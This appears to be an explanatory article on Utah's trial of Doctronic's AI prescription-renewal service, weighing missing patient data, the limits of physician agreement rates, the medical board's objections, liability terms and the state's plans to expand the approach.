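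The trial's checks are better at catching the first two problems than the third. Surescripts can reveal a wrong dose, and a language model reviews every conversation for statements that depart from medical guidelines. A physician who reads the conversation can see that palpitations call for a closer look, but no reviewer can infer the blood test from a conversation that doesn't mention it.

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this objection in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. They note that public materials don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help either, because nothing in the case looks doubtful.

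The state's memo acknowledges that Surescripts, a record of filled prescriptions, can lack kidney function, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. The AI office still recommended against requiring access to a full health record. It proposed that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or book a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah's adults by one estimate the memo cites.

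Missing data also limits what the agreement rate can show. If the reviewing physicians see only what the system collected, they will approve the levothyroxine renewal too, and the case will count as agreement. To find such errors, the state would have to compare a random sample of renewals with the patients' full records or follow the patients afterwards. Neither the 91 percent agreement rate nor the 13 flags can be used as a hallucination rate, because they don't separate hallucinations from poor judgement. Doctronic's earlier study found no clinical hallucinations in its 500 visits, but those visits were not renewals.

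### Access against reassessment

The state's main argument is that running out of medicine also harms patients. Its memo cites estimates linking failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Nearly every county in Utah has a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. A new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can process a renewal in minutes.

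The memo also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suppose. Clinicians often work through a queue of requests from colleagues' patients without closely reviewing recent tests. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. By this argument, requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that other ways of getting a refill don't meet.

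This is a fair reason not to compare the AI with an ideal physician, but the memo identifies a weakness in comparing it with pharmacists and emergency doctors instead. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may know her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Records over time matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the trial only after it began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep getting refills without this review may stay on poor treatments for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The American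 Medical Association has also warned against treating renewals as routine.

The state refused to suspend the trial because physicians were still approving every renewal. That reason applies to phase one but not to the later phases, the ones the board had objected to. The state also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. However, Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

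Who pays for an error is also in dispute. According to the memo, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The AI office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue.

The trial has not yet shown whether the benefits outweigh these risks. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. There were also fewer than 600 renewals, too few to detect a change in hospital visits. Patients choose whether to use the service, so those who do may already be more or less reliable than others in taking their medicine. A convincing test would compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, and would include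 patients who would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

### The trial in December 2026

The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October, and its terms allowed one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as operating in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Nonalgorithmic's account describes the planned phases but doesn't make clear which one the trial has reached.

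Outside review of the pilot started late. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of the legal scholar Michelle Mello's commentary, reported that there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since begun a review, but it is using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

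Utah is extending the approach to other companies and kinds of care. In October it announced outside evaluators and trials that include acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). On 2 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the virtual clinic plans to start renewing some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients this year.
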